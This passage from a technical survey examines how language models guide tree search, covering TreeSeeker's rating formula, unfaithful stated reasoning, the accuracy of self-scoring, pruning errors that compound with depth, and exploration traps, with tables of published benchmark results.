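A more structured approach is to have the model rate each option on a few scales before it chooses. *TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) does this for web research. It divides a question into sub-goals and gives each one a tree of possible paths, such as different queries, sources or hypotheses. In every round, the model reads a summary of all the trees, including the evidence, conflicts and past failures on each path. Unlike the model in LLM-First Search, it can see the alternatives.

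For each sub-goal that it decides to advance, the model compares three operations. Exploit continues a promising path, explore tries uncertain alternatives, and prune abandons an unproductive continuation and returns to an earlier point. It rates each operation as low, medium or high on three scales:

- value, the progress it expects
- uncertainty, the information it expects to gain
- risk, the chance of spending budget on a misleading line

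The method converts the ratings to 0, 1 and 2 and selects the operation with the highest score, where

score = value + uncertainty − risk

Suppose the sub-goal is to find the year when a company opened its first factory. One path has found the company's own history page, and two newspaper archives remain untried. The model might rate the operations like this:

| Operation | Value | Uncertainty | Risk | Score |
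|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the history page | High (2) | Low (0) | Low (0) | 2 |
| Explore the two archives | Medium (1) | High (2) | Medium (1) | 2 |
| Prune the history page | Low (0) | Low (0) | Medium (1) | −1 |

Exploit and explore tie, and the formula has no rule for breaking ties. Ties should be fairly common, because the 27 combinations of ratings produce only seven possible scores, the whole numbers from −2 to 4. If every combination were equally likely and the three operations were independent, two or more operations would share the top score in about 27% of decisions. Real ratings won't be spread so evenly, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

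In practice, the model breaks the tie itself. The published prompt never states the sum and forbids numeric scores. The model must give the three ratings in words and then name the operation. The prompt's guidance also differs from the formula. It recommends exploit when value is high and both risk and uncertainty are low, which would select the history page in the example. In the formula, however, uncertainty adds to the score of every operation, so a promising path loses points as the model becomes surer of it. If the archives also had high value, they would win 3 to 2 under the formula, even though the history page would still fit the prompt's description of a path to exploit.

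The formula also conflicts with how the prompt treats unavailable operations, such as exploring when only one path remains. The prompt assigns these low value, high uncertainty and high risk so that they are "clearly dominated", but the formula scores them 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. An available operation with medium value, low uncertainty and high risk would score −1 and rank below an unavailable one.

Pruning depends partly on how many times the model has selected a path without finding useful evidence. The model may consider pruning after eight such selections and must prune after twelve. This operation, called "backtrack" in the prompt, clears the path's accumulated context, leaves a short note about what went wrong and keeps the path available for a fresh attempt.

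### What TreeSeeker's results support

Shi and colleagues tested the system on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of web research questions, and on random samples of 100 questions each from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. They averaged three runs. The closest comparison is with Flash-Searcher, which also searches over several paths but follows a fixed schedule. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

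| System and model | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Searcher, GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| TreeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 56.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| Flash-Searcher, GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| TreeSeeker, GPT-4.1 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 20.3 |

TreeSeeker is ahead in all six comparisons. On XBench-DeepSearch with GPT-5.2, it also used slightly fewer tokens than Flash-Searcher and made about 72 tool calls per question instead of 90. But the leads are small for samples of this size. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and repeated runs on the same questions narrow it only partly. The comparison is more precise than that margin suggests because both systems ran on the same questions, but a 4-point lead on BrowseComp is only 12 more correct answers out of 300.

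The ablations, all on XBench-DeepSearch, remove one part at a time. Removing the ratings of value, uncertainty and risk lowered the score by 4.3 points to 52.0. Allowing the model only to exploit lowered the score by 8.3 points to 48.0. Removing the latest raw search results from each path's record lowered it by 5.0 points, so the ratings mattered no more than keeping those results.

The larger drop shows that being able to open new paths and return from bad ones is useful, but it gives little evidence of how well the model chooses between the two. The 4.3 points are more relevant, but they are the effect of the whole rating procedure, and any prompt that made the model compare three concrete options might have helped as much. Testing the formula itself would require one version in which the program computes the sum and picks the operation, and another with the same ratings but a different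 rule.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the choice

In both systems, the model writes reasons along with its decision. A developer who reads "the remaining numbers cannot reach the target" will assume that this is why the model left the path. Neither Herr and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested whether the written reasons are what drive the decision, so the evidence has to come from other decisions that models make step by step.

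Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move, which revealed its current preference. This preference typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

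The model's changes of preferred move also had little to do with corrected facts. The researchers questioned it about its surroundings as it reasoned, and the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred move changed. Three times, the model correctly reported a wall in its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

The written reasoning still strongly influenced the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues appended a sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its probability for the original move was below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the move in under 10% of cases.

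*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) found similar susceptibility in household tasks, where a model chose between two actions. Given a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases. Training the model to compare actions reduced this to 28.25%. The trained model chose correctly 86.5% of the time when it wrote its own rationale and 80.75% of the time with none, so most of its correct choices didn't depend on writing one.

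These results are compatible. Changing the text changes what the model does, but the text can still be a poor record of how the model reached its preference. So in search, a misleading phrase early in the reasoning could be enough to cause a switch.

A model's decision can also fail to follow from the reasons it gives. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write down their estimated chance of winning, the break-even chance, the rule for comparing the two and a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's actions had only a 0.7% mismatch with its stated decisions, but those decisions often didn't follow from the rule. In one hand, the model estimated a 42% chance of winning against a break-even point of 16.7%. Under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised, but it only called, arguing that the hand was too marginal for a raise.

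Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were on the cautious side. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplied rules made up a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

TreeSeeker's output would allow the same kind of check, since a program could compute the score from the ratings and count how often the model names a different operation. Agreement would not prove that the ratings came before the choice. The required format asks the model to explain in free text how the scores led to its choice before it writes the scores, so it can state a choice and then fill in ratings to match. Putting the ratings before the explanation would remove this problem, although a reasoning model may still have decided before it writes any visible output.

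Stated confidence has a related weakness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later either commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness. If this carries over to search, high reported confidence in a path may mostly indicate that the model will stay on it. The "decision confidence" group in the exploration prompt would then partly restate the decision it is supposed to inform.

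### Rewording and reordering the choice

TreeSeeker provides the most direct evidence that instructions change how much a model explores. With the three ratings in the prompt, the model chose exploit in 51% of decisions, explore in 43% and prune in 5%. Without them, exploit fell to 37%, explore rose to 61% and prune dropped to 2%. Both versions used the same model and operations. The shift partly reflects the different states each version reached, because early choices affect later states.

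Smaller edits can also have large effects. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain on many of them, even ones they could answer correctly. Offering "explore" as a reply could likewise cause some switches unrelated to the state of the search.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how the conversation presented an earlier claim that the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted. When the assistant had stated the claim confidently, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points. When an insistent user made the claim, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points, while Gemma's hardly changed. The insistent user also asked for confirmation of the claim, so the pressure may not be the only cause. Still, a note in the search history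 that describes a path as "clearly promising" could affect whether the model switches paths next as much as the evidence on that path does.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that having models write out their reasoning before answering systematically changed how they explored in bandit tasks, where a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The exploration prompt in LLM-First Search asks for step-by-step reasoning, so its switch rate may not carry over to a version that returns only "true" or "false".

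The order of the options also affects the model's choice. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) had models draw repeatedly from decks of cards with different payoffs. Shuffling the decks' order in the prompt reduced position bias but did not remove it. TreeSeeker's prompt always lists exploit first, explore second and backtrack third. Running the same saved states through the prompt with that order reversed would show how many choices depend on it.

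## Scoring branches and discarding the right one

Many systems permanently delete a branch if its estimated value is low, without any further check. The accuracy of these estimates therefore matters more for pruning than for any other decision in the search.

### Where the scores come from

A prompt can ask for a label instead of a number between 0 and 1. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 label each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asked three times per state, converted the labels to numbers and added them. The choice of numbers can change which state ranks higher. If "sure" counts 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "impossible" 0, a state with three "maybe" labels beats a state with one "sure" and two "impossible" labels by 1.5 to 1. If "sure" counts 10 and "maybe" 1, the second state wins by 10 to 3.

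When a single state is hard to rate, the model can vote among several. In a creative writing task, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five plans and vote five times on the most promising one, and the program continued only with the winner. Voting ranks the plans against each other without measuring how good any of them is, so it can't reveal that all five are bad.

Other methods read the score from token probabilities. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, asked a model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) describes a measure that needs no question at all, because it uses the text the model has already generated:

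V = (sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens on the path) / (number of tokens on the path)

The average log-probability of a path measures how predictable its text was to the model, not how much progress it made. In the puzzle with a target of 50, "66 − 39 = 27" is correct and easy to predict, but useless. The average can also hide a single mistake. In a path of 200 tokens, one token with a log-probability of −3 instead of −0.1 lowers the score by less than 0.015.

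In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether token probabilities early in a small model's reasoning predict a correct answer. Over the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, token confidence ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 51.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that read the model's internal activations did so 75.8% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from recognising hard questions, but the classifier still ranked the correct answer first 74% of the time when both answers were to the same question. A search needs this kind of comparison because all its branches belong to one problem. Kirin tested only one model, with 2.6 billion parameters, on one family of questions. Token confidence may work better elsewhere, but this result is a reason to test it before relying on it.

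A prompt can ask the model to look a few steps ahead before it scores a state. Yao and colleagues did this so that GPT-4 could confirm that 5, 5 and 14 make 24 by adding them. But looking further ahead may not affect the model's judgement. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the positions that models considered while choosing moves in a two-player game. The models examined deeper positions, but the values of the positions right after their own possible moves predicted their choices better than the whole tree did. In earlier research on human players, the whole tree predicted choices better.

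### Ranking and calibration

A value estimate can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if, among the states that score 0.7, about 70% can lead to a solution. It ranks well if good states score higher than bad ones. In the four-number puzzle, where two of the 24 opening operations can lead to 50, a judge that gave every operation a score of 1/12 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A judge that gave 0.9 to the two good operations and 0.8 to the rest would rank them perfectly but be badly overconfident.

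Keeping the best k states requires only that the judge rank them well, but deleting every state below a threshold also requires the scores themselves to be accurate. With a threshold of 0.5, the overconfident judge would prune none of the 24 operations.

Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could rank and classify database queries. Given pairs of one correct and one wrong query, it scored the correct one higher in 76.5% of pairs. When it classified single queries as correct or wrong, its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was only 54.9 out of 100. Its scores were more useful for ranking queries than for deciding which to reject.

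### Deleting a branch or postponing it

For Game of 24, Yao and colleagues kept only the best few states at each level, a rule that Herr and colleagues later adapted. For crosswords, they used depth-first search, which follows one path at a time. When a state's score is at or below a threshold, the search deletes everything beneath that state and returns to the one before it. The queue in LLM-First Search, by contrast, only postpones low-ranked steps.

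An example from Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, shows the difference. The numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, the target is 24, and the scores are hypothetical averages from a judge:

| First step | Numbers left | Score | Can reach 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 7, 8, 2 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 76 | Yes, as (7 − 1) × 4 |

A rule that keeps only the two highest-scoring states discards the only one that leads to a solution. Best-first search with the same scores explores two small dead ends and then solves the puzzle.

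Qian and colleagues propose a rule between these extremes, which deletes a branch only if it trails the leader by more than a set gap. With a gap of 6 or more, the third state survives. To set the gap, they run the search on practice tasks, use a verifier afterwards to find the branches that could have led to a solution, and record how far those trailed. The rule allows for the scores' usual error without correcting it. Adding it to a tool-use search method that already pruned branches raised average task performance by 4.38 points with a budget of 100 requests. It also cut requests by about 19% in runs that ended before the budget ran out. The statistical guarantee covers only the paths of the original search, not the different paths the search may take once the rule starts deleting branches.

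### How small errors compound

Suppose only one branch leads to a solution, and at each level the controller drops it with probability e. The branch survives the first level with probability 1 − e. It then has to survive the second level too, which multiplies the chance by 1 − e again. After d levels, the probability that the branch is still there is

(1 − e)^d

Small error rates compound with depth. If a controller drops the good branch 5% of the time at each level, the branch survives 20 levels with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. With a 10% error rate and six levels, the depth of seven-number Countdown, the probability is 0.9^6, or 53%. For a 90% chance of survival over 20 levels, the error rate per level must be at most about 0.5%.

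The formula assumes that each level has only one good branch. If each level had two, and the controller dropped each independently with probability 10%, it would lose both at a given level 1% of the time. Over six levels, it would have a 94% chance of always keeping at least one. A second good branch therefore makes pruning much safer, but a judge that misunderstands the problem will probably underrate both.

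The formula also assumes the same error rate for every problem. Suppose the judge never drops the good branch on half of the problems and drops it 20% of the time at each level on the other half. The average error rate is still 10%, but the good branch survives all six levels on 63% of problems instead of 53%. The failures are concentrated in the problems the judge scores least accurately, which are also the ones where users most need the search.

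Errors compound in another way in Yao and colleagues' crossword search, which deletes a state if the model calls any remaining clue impossible. With nine clues left and a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, the search would delete a good state 17% of the time.

### Why the top score is often too high

A search follows the branch with the highest score, which may be the highest because the branch is good or because the judge overrated it. The more branches the search compares, the more chances the judge has to badly overrate a dead end.

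Suppose a judge gives the only good branch 0.6 on average and each dead end 0.4, and individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation is independent and follows a normal distribution, these are the results:

| Branches compared | Average score of the best-looking dead end | Chance that the good branch ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 79% |
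| 20 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 84 | 0.64 | 35% |

The judge is equally good in every row, and only the number of branches changes. The figure of 84 is the number of possible opening operations in seven-number Countdown. In the last row, the highest score among the dead ends is, on average, above the good branch's score.

If the variation is random, averaging repeated scores solves the problem. Averaging 16 scores per branch would cut the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.025, and the good branch would nearly always score highest. But if the judge consistently overrates certain dead ends, perhaps because their numbers are close to the target, all 16 scores will contain the same error. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in language models generally, more sampling can reduce random variation without reducing a shared systematic error.

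Qian and colleagues measured systematic scoring error on the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through 50 points. They averaged 16 independent scores for each possible next step. At what they call conflict frontiers, the step on the best route still ranked 5.11 on average. Keeping only the top four steps discarded it at 64.4% of these frontiers, and keeping the top six discarded it at 39.1%. In 24 problems with such frontiers, the top-four rule never kept the best route to the end, and the top-six rule kept it once.

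These rates apply to a selected set of hard decisions, not to an average frontier. Losing the best route also doesn't prevent a solution in this problem, since a slightly longer round trip is still valid. In Countdown or a proof, the same error could leave no path to a solution.

Their theory shows how much worse than the best branch another branch must be before the controller can safely delete it. Let L be the largest possible error in the judge's average score for a branch. A bad branch may score L too high and a good one L too low, so the visible difference can be 2L smaller than the real one. The controller can't see these errors, so it must require a visible difference of at least 2L before it deletes anything. The real difference therefore has to exceed 4L. If L is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the controller can't safely delete a branch whose real value is only 0.15 below the best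 one, however many times the model scores it.

### Pruning in Tree of Thoughts

The crossword experiment in *Tree of Thoughts* was an early test of what happens when a search stops deleting branches. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 20 crosswords of five by five letters, with at most 100 search steps each. At the end, the program submitted the deepest state it had explored. These are the percentages correct:

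| Version | Letters | Words | Whole games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pruning | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| With pruning, and an answer key to select the best state | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |

Pruning clearly helped on average because it kept the search from spending its 100 steps on hopeless boards, but it also discarded correct work. GPT-4 mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", and an error like this is enough to make the program abandon a correct board. Without pruning, the search reached the full solution in four games, although it submitted only one of those solutions. The search with pruning couldn't solve three of those four games within 100 steps.

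The difference in whole games solved is only four against one, out of 20 games. The 200 words give stronger evidence, though words in the same crossword aren't independent. The last row also shows a problem besides deletion: in three further games, the search found the solution and then submitted something else.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen and colleagues asked how accurate a judge must be before tree search is worth using. They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. They tested both methods on two sets of database questions, Spider and Bird, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solved by writing Python code.

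They first simulated judges of different quality. The program compared each answer with the correct one to get a fully accurate score, then inverted that score with a set probability. When the judge was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform re-ranking. Real judges don't make errors at random, so 90% is not a universal threshold, but the simulation shows that tree search depends much more on the judge's accuracy than re-ranking does.

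They then measured how often real models scored the correct program above a wrong one. CodeLlama-13B had written the programs, so its rows are the self-judged case:

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the result of running the program | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the result | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
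| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

On Bird, CodeLlama judged its own queries no better than chance. In half of the 50 errors the researchers examined, it had preferred a query that wouldn't run, which explains why running the queries helped so much.

The full systems performed as the simulation predicted. On Spider, CodeLlama answered 62.3% of questions correctly with a single attempt. Re-ranking with its own scores lowered this to 57.5%, and tree search lowered it to 55.5%. With execution results, tree search reached 62.5% and re-ranking 65.5%. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Chen and colleagues found that once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

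All these models are years out of date, and current ones would judge such programs far better. But people now use search on much harder problems, so the relevant measure is a model's accuracy on the task at hand. Developers can measure this in the same way, with pairs of correct and wrong attempts.

### Trained scorers have the same problem

If self-judgement is unreliable, a separate model can be trained to score partial solutions instead. The next three studies used such scorers, so they don't measure self-judgement, but they show how a search behaves when even a model trained for scoring makes mistakes.

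Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared a search that prunes at every step with simply writing many independent solutions. They used two kinds of scorer. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, and a process reward model judges whether each step is correct. The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. The table gives the search's lead over independent solutions in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark:

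| Scorer | Finished solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The scorer helps at every difficulty level when there is one finished solution, but with 32 the search does worse than independent solutions at every level, and by far more on hard problems than on easy ones. The comparison also favored the search, which generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, while each independent solution needed only its own steps.

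Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failures with the outcome value model to selection errors, in which the search generated at least one partial solution that could still succeed but kept none of these at some step. They also varied the number of first-step candidates up to 256. With more candidates, more problems had a good one among them, but the share of problems where the scorer kept a good one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. This pattern is to be expected when a wider search finds more branches that the scorer overrates.

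Choosing candidates partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, made the search keep a good path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. This gain shows that strict ranking had been discarding good paths. Coverage, however, favours independent solutions because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 is correct. A user without an external check would still have to work out which one is correct.

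*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* avoids this problem by requiring each method to submit one answer. It tested the methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its matching process reward model. Writing eight complete solutions and returning the one with the best final score averaged 72.7% accuracy. Keeping the best four paths at each step averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither result was significantly different from the first, but both methods generated considerably more text. Best-first search averaged 46.0%, or 48.1% when it favoured deeper states.

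At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the scorer often failed to pick a correct answer that was available. It was also less reliable in the middle of a solution, where the correlation between score and correctness was about 0.37, compared with about 0.5 ten steps later, near the end. Tree search, unlike choosing among finished solutions, has to use those earlier scores.

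A search can rely too heavily on its scores even when it deletes no branches. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran Monte Carlo tree search with Llama 2 7B and a trained value network. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when the token budget rose from 6,000–8,000 to 16,000–18,000. In the failed searches, the extra visits went to a few favoured steps, and better steps were barely tested.

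Their remedy was Sequential Halving, which drops candidates only after giving each an equal trial. With 8 candidate steps and 24 visits, each step gets one visit and the worse half is dropped. The remaining four get two visits each, and the last two get four each. With this rule and some added randomness, accuracy at the largest budget was 58.4% instead of 53.6%. The method still prunes heavily, but it bases its final choice on more visits per step than its first cut.

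### Scoring progress since the last state

Another approach changes what the score measures. Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, which Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, released in March 2026, asks the model how much the latest step improved on the state before it. The aim is to counter the tendency of models to give mediocre states high scores. The method answers questions that need facts from several documents, and the same model searches and scores. The value of a new state is

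V(new state) = Φ(V(parent state) + Δ)

Here Δ is the model's score for the latest step, a whole number from −4 to +4, and Φ keeps the result between 1 and 10. The opening state has a value of 1. If the first search finds a key fact and scores +3, the value rises to 4. If the next search returns the same fact, the model should give −1 or less, and the value drops to 3 or below. The program prompts the model to try a different line after a step without gain, to continue after a gain, and to answer at a value of 8.

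The program then divides the values by 10 and chooses the next state to expand at random, with a probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the fraction of the budget that remains, counting either tool calls or tokens, whichever is lower. With the full budget, a state with a value of 0.6 is twice as likely to come next as one with 0.3. With a quarter of the budget left, it is 16 times as likely, and with a tenth left, 1,024 times. Early in the search a low score only postpones a branch, but near the end it practically deletes it.

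Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B with 10 tool calls per question. The figures are average percentages of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a majority vote | 26.8 |
| Tree, next state chosen at random | 21.5 |
| Tree with the model's scores | 30.9 |
| Tree with scores and the budget rule | 38.8 |

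The tree alone hurt performance, but adding the model's scores more than made up for the loss. With 5 tool calls, the full method scored 33.8%, about the same as the 33.4% that the majority vote scored with 20. This is good evidence that a model's own scores can guide a search for documents.

The gain isn't evidence that scoring progress works better than scoring states directly, because no version used absolute scores with everything else unchanged. The prompt also includes the previous value, a description of each part of the 1-to-10 scale and an instruction to keep the new total within range. A model could therefore judge the new state in absolute terms and subtract the previous value, which would bring back the overconfidence that the method is meant to avoid. The prompt also contains an instruction to be "harsh" and to avoid positive scores when the evidence is weak, which alone might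 have produced some of the gain.

Errors in progress scores add up along the path. Overrating every state by two points doesn't change the ranking, but overrating every step by half a point makes a six-step path look three points better than it is, enough to lift a value of 5 to the answering threshold of 8. Li and colleagues prove that the search will reach this threshold with high probability if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that there is a path on which the score rises at every step, and it doesn't show that the answer will be correct.

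### When a model's own scores help

Game of 24 was an early success for self-scoring. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. Keeping the five best states at each level solved 74% of them, and keeping only one solved 45%. When GPT-4 instead wrote 100 separate solutions per game, it solved only 49%, even with an answer check to find any correct one.

Game of 24 suits self-scoring because a solution takes only three steps, so pruning errors have few chances to compound, and a few trial sums often show whether a state is hopeless. The same kind of rule did poorly on the longer Countdown games in Herr and colleagues' tests. The model must also be able to judge states well. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 cut success in Game of 24 from 74% to 19%, although the weaker model also proposed worse steps.

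Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, separated the two roles on WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. At each page, one model proposed actions and another scored them, and the program took the action with the highest score. These are the success rates in per cent on 500 tasks, with three attempts at each:

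| Scoring model | GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes | GPT-4o proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 40.8 |

A better proposer made little difference, while a better scorer raised success by about 15 points. GPT-4o scored its own proposals as well as it scored those of GPT-3.5, so judging its own work did not visibly hurt its scoring on this task. A reasoning model of the same size as the small Llama was no better as a scorer, with success rates of 24.6% and 25.6%. Training the small Llama to predict the best next action and its result before giving a score raised the rates to 36.6% and 40.6%, close to GPT-4o, without any human labels. The table compares scorers only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on taking the model's first proposed action.

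## Staying on a path too long or leaving it too soon

A search that deletes no paths can still fail if the model uses its budget on the wrong ones. The model may follow a poor path while better ones remain unexplored in the frontier, or leave a good path just before it reaches a solution. Researchers have observed both errors, mostly in different settings. Models that query an environment one step at a time tend to stay on a path too long, whereas some reasoning models change approach too often within their written reasoning.

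### Three tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. The score is the best value found divided by the best possible value, so trying a bad option uses up a query but carries no other penalty. Each task contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find early.

- In HillSearch, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak of height 20.
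- In TreeSearch, the model reveals the values in a tree one node at a time and can only query neighbours of nodes it already knows. Some branches rise early and then level off.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition that needs four particular variables to be right together. Getting three of them right earns nothing, so the score gives no hint of how close the model is.

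The tree's root leads to three trap gateways and three good ones, and each gateway opens into five long chains. A trap gateway is worth 2 and a good one is worth 1. On a trap chain, the first six nodes each add 1, and after that only every fourth node does. On a good chain, every node adds 4, up to the maximum of 45 at the twelfth query.

The trap therefore looks better for only one step. One node below the gateways, the trap chain is at 3 and the good chain is at 5. The prompt also states that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so a rise of 4 is the fastest possible. A searcher could query all six gateways and one node below each, then follow the best chain to its end, using 22 queries, which is within the smallest budget of 36.

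Each baseline is a rule a few lines long. On the curve, the program uses 80% of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest near the best point. In the tree, it picks the next node at random but favours nodes whose parent had a high value. For the conditions, it tries random settings for half the budget, then changes one variable at a time in the best setting so far.

These are average scores on one instance of each task, with the number of queries in the column headings:

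| Model | Hill, 36 | Hill, 48 | Tree, 36 | Tree, 60 | MaxSat, 36 | MaxSat, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
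| Few-line baseline | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

No model beat the baseline on any task, although Qwen3-4B came close on the tree with 60 queries. The same people designed the traps and the baselines, which gave the baselines an advantage. But the result doesn't depend on carefully tuning the baseline's settings. With 48 queries, the tree rule beat every model over a wide range of settings, and even its greediest version did about as well as Qwen2.5-7B.

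GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores don't measure how well it performs when it reasons before each query. But GPT-5 mini scored lower in every column when its reasoning was raised to medium.

### Following a branch to its end

JafariRaviz and colleagues examined the individual choices of only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the curve, it typically spread out its first six queries and then placed the rest around low hills. In the tree, it nearly always moved to a neighbour of the node it had just queried and continued to the end of the chain, regardless of the values it found. With the conditions, it changed only a few variables at a time.

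The other models' tree scores are consistent with the same behavior. With 36 queries, a searcher that picked a gateway at random and followed one chain as far as it could would reach 45 half the time and otherwise end on a trap chain at 15, for an average score of 0.67. GPT-5 scored lower, at 0.58. With 48 queries, the random searcher would hardly improve, because a trap chain is about 40 nodes long and leaves too few queries to complete a good one. GPT-5 rose only to 0.63.

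Persistence seemed to help LLM-First Search, but Countdown paths are short, whereas one trap chain can use up the entire budget.

### Why splitting the budget helps

The first remedy divides the budget among separate runs that share no information and keeps the best result. In theory, this cannot beat the best possible single run, because one long run could make all the same queries and find at least as good a value. This also holds in the tree, because every separate run starts from the root and their combined queries therefore obey the rule about neighbours.

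Splitting helps anyway because the models' single runs are far from the best possible. Each new run forces the model back to the root, a switch it fails to make on its own. The table compares two models with the searcher that picks a gateway at random and follows one chain. The searcher's scores are calculated from the values in the tree.

| 36 queries in total | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs |
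|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gateway, one chain | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Splitting the 36 queries into three runs gives each run 12, exactly enough to finish a good chain, and the random searcher has a one-in-eight chance of starting in a trap all three times. Splitting them into four gives each run nine, too few to finish even a good chain. Splitting therefore works best when somebody knows how long a good path is.

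JafariRaviz and colleagues also derive a general condition. Let q(x) be the chance that a run with budget x succeeds. Then p separate runs beat a single one when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

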